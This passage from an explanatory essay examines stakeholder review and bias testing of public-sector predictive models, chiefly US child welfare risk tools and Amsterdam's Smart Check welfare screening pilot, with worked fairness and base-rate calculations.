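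But explanations of adverse decisions are a poor way to find rare, severe errors. They arrive after the harm, and each applicant sees only their own. They also go only to people who received an adverse decision, so a borrower whom a model wrongly approved for a ruinous loan would never receive one. Requiring vendors to list which groups and conditions they tested, and which they did not, would be less burdensome than requiring a full impact assessment. It would at least stop vendors from presenting a lack of testing as a lack of known limitations.

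## What does review by affected people add, and what happened in Amsterdam?

Documentation and audits mostly cover harms that a developer or auditor thought to look for. In a stakeholder review, an organisation asks the people a model affects what else could go wrong. These people include those the model will judge, the staff who will use its output, and groups that represent them. Some reviews start before anyone has decided to build a model, others when it is nearly finished or already in use. Reviewers can occasionally block a model, but often they can only advise.

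Developers can use a test set to measure how often a model is wrong, but not how a false accusation harms the person accused or how staff will behave once they have a score. Developers also tend to assume during testing that the model should exist.

### Families and caseworkers in US child welfare

Some US child-protection agencies use a predictive model to help decide which reported families to investigate. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, while the workers who use it are judging whether the child is safe now. A test could show that the tool predicts foster care well without showing that it helps workers judge a child's current safety.

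For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the child welfare system and people who worked in it. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral.

Many of their objections would never come up in an accuracy test. Parents described investigators searching their cupboards and strip-searching their children. One parent called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. In an accuracy test, an investigation that finds nothing counts as one false positive, regardless of the harm it does to the family. Another participant argued that six earlier cases on a family's record might show that the agency had failed to help six times, although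 a model would probably count them as signs of a risky parent.

Workers worried that they would be blamed if they overrode a high score and the child later died, because the score would be evidence against them. Staff may therefore rarely disagree with a model, even when their agency tells them they are free to. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites research in which frontline workers asked a supervisor for approval before overriding a score they thought was wrong. Staff may also not realise that parts of their tools are automated. The caseworkers in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) recognised the automated parts only when the researchers asked about them explicitly.

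Participants also proposed alternatives, such as a tool that advises teachers and doctors when not to report a family, or an analysis of how well the agencies themselves perform. Others wanted the money to go directly to families.

Stapleton and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and a parents' organisation, so their survey is not a representative sample of affected people. Few participants had been in foster care or adopted. Someone whom an agency failed to protect as a child might give more weight to the cases a model would catch.

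### Testing one of the fears

Many participants expected the models to increase surveillance, particularly of Black families. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 referrals. For a random selection of reported families, teams of about five workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the child's risk of entering foster care. The workers didn't have to look at the score or follow it.

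Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams investigated about the same share of families with or without the score, but with it they investigated low-risk Black children less often. This is the opposite of what the workshop participants feared, though Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score would have alone. The model was a form of logistic regression, and the workers had a clear idea of what went into it.

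This is strong evidence that a well-run tool can help children, but some objections remain. Hospital records don't show what an investigation does to a family, and the trial didn't compare the tool with spending the money on support. The trial also took place in one county, where workers discussed each case as a group. An agency elsewhere could test the participants' fear of surveillance by running the same kind of trial.

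### Advice without power

Critics of stakeholder review say it changes little if the organisation can ignore the result. The ACLU (2022), a US civil liberties group, objected when a draft of NIST's AI risk framework gave affected communities a "consultative" role. It wanted these communities to be key decision-makers, able to contest decisions and to opt out of algorithmic evaluation without penalty. It also asked for more guidance on whether to build a system at all. A participant in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops suspected that the sessions were a way for the tools' inventors to anticipate objections and resist them better.

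Affected people have sometimes got the outcome they wanted without a formal role. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

A veto can also do harm. If parents had blocked the tool that Grimon and Mills studied, more children would probably have ended up in hospital. Deciding who should hold the veto is also hard, since parents, children and caseworkers may want different things. But if reviewers have no power over whether a project goes ahead, their most basic objection can't have any effect, however good it is, as happened in Amsterdam.

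### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of them.

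Amsterdam had good reason to be careful because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the authorities, partly relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud.

The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, with 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

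The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the model. Its training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of these "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

A rough calculation shows why the gap between 50% and 7% matters. Suppose that a model's scores are accurate probabilities when half of all cases are positive, and that the only change in real use is that this share falls to 7%. If $p$ is the score and $p'$ is the real probability, then

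$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.07/0.93}{0.5/0.5}$$

A score of 0.56 then means a real probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with a real probability above 56%, the city would need a cut-off of about 0.94. These numbers illustrate how a cut-off that looks strict on the training data can, in use, flag applications with a low real probability. They are not estimates for Smart Check, because the 7% counts flags by staff, not confirmed problems.

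### What the Participation Council said

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City employees first presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, two years after the design work began. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the project.

The council gave several reasons, according to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site. The model used year of birth, and the council thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It was also concerned that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Its broadest objection was that processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

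Because fraud is rare, even an accurate model can send mostly innocent people to investigators. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a tool catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. Smart Check was meant to detect errors as well as fraud, so a larger share of its flags would have been correct.

The city removed year of birth and other potentially discriminatory inputs, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it declined to stop the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. The council then withdrew.

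Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He may be right, since many members objected to its purpose as well as its design. The consultation was limited in that the council could influence how the city built the model, but not whether it built one. Amsterdam's elected politicians had even less say, because they learned of the project in March 2023, after the city had been working on it for years.

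### Four ways to measure unfair errors

The city also tested the model for bias, which required choosing a measure. Lighthouse gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
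| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city decided to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

Narrowing the gap between groups on one measure can widen it on another. The second row is the first row multiplied by the fourth, so 34.6% × 39.6% gives 13.7%. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7% while still flagging 53% of non-Dutch applicants. Then 26% of their flags would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, and the gap in the last row would have more than doubled. Developers can calculate all four measures from the same test, but which one to equalise depends on which harm matters most, and people who have been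 through an investigation know more about that than data scientists do.

### The first test and the reweighting

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

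The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications with real problems, they gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. They did the reverse among applications without problems. If non-Western applicants tended to have more addresses on file, for example, the new weights would have made the model less likely to treat several addresses as a warning sign.

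On the data the city had, the new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and its accuracy improved by 20% in internal tests. The city did not try to correct other differences, and Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes.

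### The 2023 pilot

April 2023 seems the most likely start date for the pilot with real applicants, because both of the city's own accounts, the Algorithm Register and openresearch.amsterdam, give it. The city had planned to start in March, and Lighthouse gives June.

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse, the bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number rose, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem.

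In the city's more favourable account, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is more convincing on performance because Lighthouse published the underlying figures, which came from the city. But the city ran the tests itself, returned only totals to protect applicants' privacy, and couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

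"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and that gap could easily be due to chance. With higher error rates, the same relative difference would be much stronger evidence. Either way, the city could not show that the model was fair. De Koning said it could not "definitely" say "this is not discriminating".

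In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the elected council agreed in April 2024. De Koning and others had wanted about one more year to refine the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam used a far less readable model for much longer. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked the city's 30,000 welfare recipients with a model of 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, investigators looked into roughly the 1,000 highest-scoring people.

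The code included a script that tested for bias, but Lighthouse reports that Rotterdam never used it. Rotterdam says it suspended the model in 2021 after other internal assessments found bias that the city couldn't remove. The city therefore seems to have tested for bias only after the model had been selecting people for years.

Lighthouse found that the model was more than five times as likely to flag someone with the profile of a migrant mother as someone with the profile of a single Dutch man. Age was the model's most important input, and being young raised the score. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

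### What transparency helped with

Because Smart Check had 15 named inputs, the Participation Council could object to a particular one and the city could remove it. Journalists could make up an applicant and see how the model would score that person. Amsterdam handed over its documents and code as soon as Lighthouse asked, while Rotterdam took nearly two years to do so.

But Lighthouse also managed to analyse Rotterdam's model. It changed one fact at a time for thousands of people and ran the model again, a method that works on any model outsiders can run. It didn't have information about who had really broken the rules in Rotterdam, so it couldn't calculate how often the model wrongly flagged each group. Amsterdam ran that calculation on its own records and shared the totals. Access to outcomes therefore mattered more for measuring bias than the model's readable form.

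The same is true of the decision to stop, which depended on the pilot's results. Openness probably made that decision easier, because officials would have had to defend a biased model in public. Groot Wassink told the council that other parties would have "rightly criticized" him.

Reading the model could not have shown in advance that it would wrongly flag more women. Gender wasn't an input, so the gap depended on how the 15 inputs differed between the men and women who applied in 2023. The model's curves don't show those differences or whether caseworkers had labelled past cases correctly. The excess of flags was easier to foresee. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low, and anyone who compared the training data with the normal 7% could have suspected this, though the model itself would not have revealed it. Lighthouse finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

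### Did the safeguards fail?

De Zwart says the city used everything in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. The tests before the pilot gave officials too much confidence, and the city told the public in its Algorithm Register that the model treated most groups more equally than staff did. Real applicants then went through unnecessary investigations, more than a year after their representatives had asked the city to stop.

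On the other reading, the safeguards worked. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results and stopped within months, whereas Rotterdam's model selected people for four years. Amsterdam's failure is also unusually visible because the city was open about it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use are still fairly rare. Other cities may therefore have worse models that nobody has examined.

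The second reading is mostly right about limiting the damage, and the first is right that the safeguards didn't predict it. The city could have avoided much of the harm by running Smart Check silently on new applications in 2023 while caseworkers continued to decide. It could then also have compared the model with staff on the same people. According to Lighthouse, the city couldn't make that comparison in the pilot because the model fully replaced the old screening.

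The pilot's result is weaker evidence that the Participation Council could predict failures, because a group that opposes every such tool will be right whenever one fails, and the council couldn't have known that the bias would reverse. But its main argument was that the city shouldn't score all applicants to find a small number of frauds, and a successful pilot wouldn't have refuted that.

Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city still had a good reason to stop, since in the pilot the model flagged more people for investigation without being noticeably better at finding problems. It is unknown whether a version with a higher cut-off would have done better than the caseworkers.

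The municipality of Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that it wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor, which can give advice without being asked. The city must explicitly weigh that advice if it arrives on time, but can still reject it. The city also appoints the members, who can't have served on the old council.

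The city has also proposed a way to study its caseworkers' bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the elected council, the city says it can't prevent bias entirely and plans to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. If staff find problems equally often in both, their suspicions do little to help them find problems. Random checks would also produce records on people no caseworker had ever suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked.
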